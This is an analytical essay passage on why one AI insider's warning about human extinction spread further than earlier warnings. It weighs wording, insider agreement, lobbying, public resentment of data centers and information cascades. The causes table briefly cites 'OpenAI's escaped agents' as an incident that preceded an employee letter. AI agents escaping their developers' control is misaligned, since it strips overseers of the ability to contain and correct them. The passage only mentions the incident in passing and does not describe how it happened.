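On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *Claims Journal* reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

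Whatever the court decides, the lawsuit could make frank warnings from company leaders both rarer and more convincing. A chief executive who admits that his product might kill everyone now gives the other side a statement to quote, so his lawyers will probably advise him to hedge. If he says it anyway, listeners have somewhat more reason to believe him, because the admission has become legally riskier.

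### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg counts at least four notable warnings from AI insiders between 2023 and Coxon's warning, most of them from people more senior than Coxon. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Each likely explanation for Coxon's greater reach also applied, at least partly, to at least one earlier warning that had much less effect.

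| Possible cause | Earlier case that also had it |
|---|---|
| Plain wording | The 2023 extinction statement; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Sacrifice | Hinton's departure from Google |
| Insider status | Leike and Sharma |
| Agreement from other insiders | The July letter from more than 1,100 employees |
| Earlier lobbying | Sharma's resignation, after months of briefings in Congress |
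| Recent AI incidents | The July letter, which followed OpenAI's escaped agents |

So none of these six causes was enough by itself, but any of them could have been necessary, and several may have worked only in combination. Since each cause can be present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, but only about half a dozen historical cases.

Wording deserves more credit than Lichtenberg gives it. He calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it says that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which a reader could take for an office dispute. Sharma's said that "the world is in peril", which names no particular danger. Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all. Coxon's resignation was the most open of the three and spread the furthest, as Soares would have predicted.

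paddo thinks the replies mattered most, because they turned one man's claim into a disclosure. The blog borrows a term for this from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they privately think once they see others doing so. If AI researchers had been in a state of pluralistic ignorance, this is how it would have ended. But the July letter had already shown 1,100 of them that they had company. Popularity also attracts replies, so Hubinger's comment may have spread partly because Coxon's post was spreading already.

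The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a San Francisco Bay Area gathering on how to persuade the public that rogue AI could wipe out humanity, where Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, appeared on stage. ControlAI had by then spent months briefing congressional offices. Such work may have prepared members to respond within hours, but according to Solender, most of Congress was only at the "concepts of a plan" stage, which suggests that few offices had a response ready. ControlAI could use its existing records to check whether the members it had briefed were more likely to call for action than similar members it hadn't.

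The public mood had also changed for reasons unrelated to extinction. Opposition to data centers became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about higher electricity rates. Hinton had no such resentment to draw on in 2023. People who already dislike AI companies for raising their electricity bills may be more willing to believe that those companies are endangering everyone's lives.

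Finally, luck may explain some of the warning's spread. Suppose each onlooker has a private hunch about whether a warning is right, and hunches are correct two times in three. If the first two people endorse the warning, the third should too, even against her own hunch, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so even millions of further endorsements add no information. Economists call this an information cascade. When the warning is wrong, the first two people will still both endorse it one time in nine. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's related idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Both processes can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are almost no evidence of whether Coxon is right.

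### How confident Coxon was

Forlini credits part of the impact to Coxon's "authoritative confidence". Coxon was confident about some things, such as that neither company was acting responsibly and that his colleagues were afraid. He also sounded unembarrassed. When he told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly", he was making light only of the word, because he immediately added that serious people in the industry expect the potential for human extinction.

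He was much less certain about the catastrophe itself, and wrote that AI *could* kill everyone. Hubinger gave a probability that allows for a nearly 90% chance of survival, and admitted that his company had no plan. Neither of them claimed that everyone will die, as Soares and Yudkowsky do in the title of their book. The most successful warning about AI so far was therefore very open but only moderately confident, so its success doesn't support sounding more confident.

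Coxon had said only what could happen and what his colleagues believed, but many listeners heard a prediction. One blog reported in its headline that he was calling "Code Red" on extinction by 2030, and the committee's senior Democrat counted him among people who make "extreme predictions". Speakers who choose their words carefully may still have to defend the bolder claims that other people remember.
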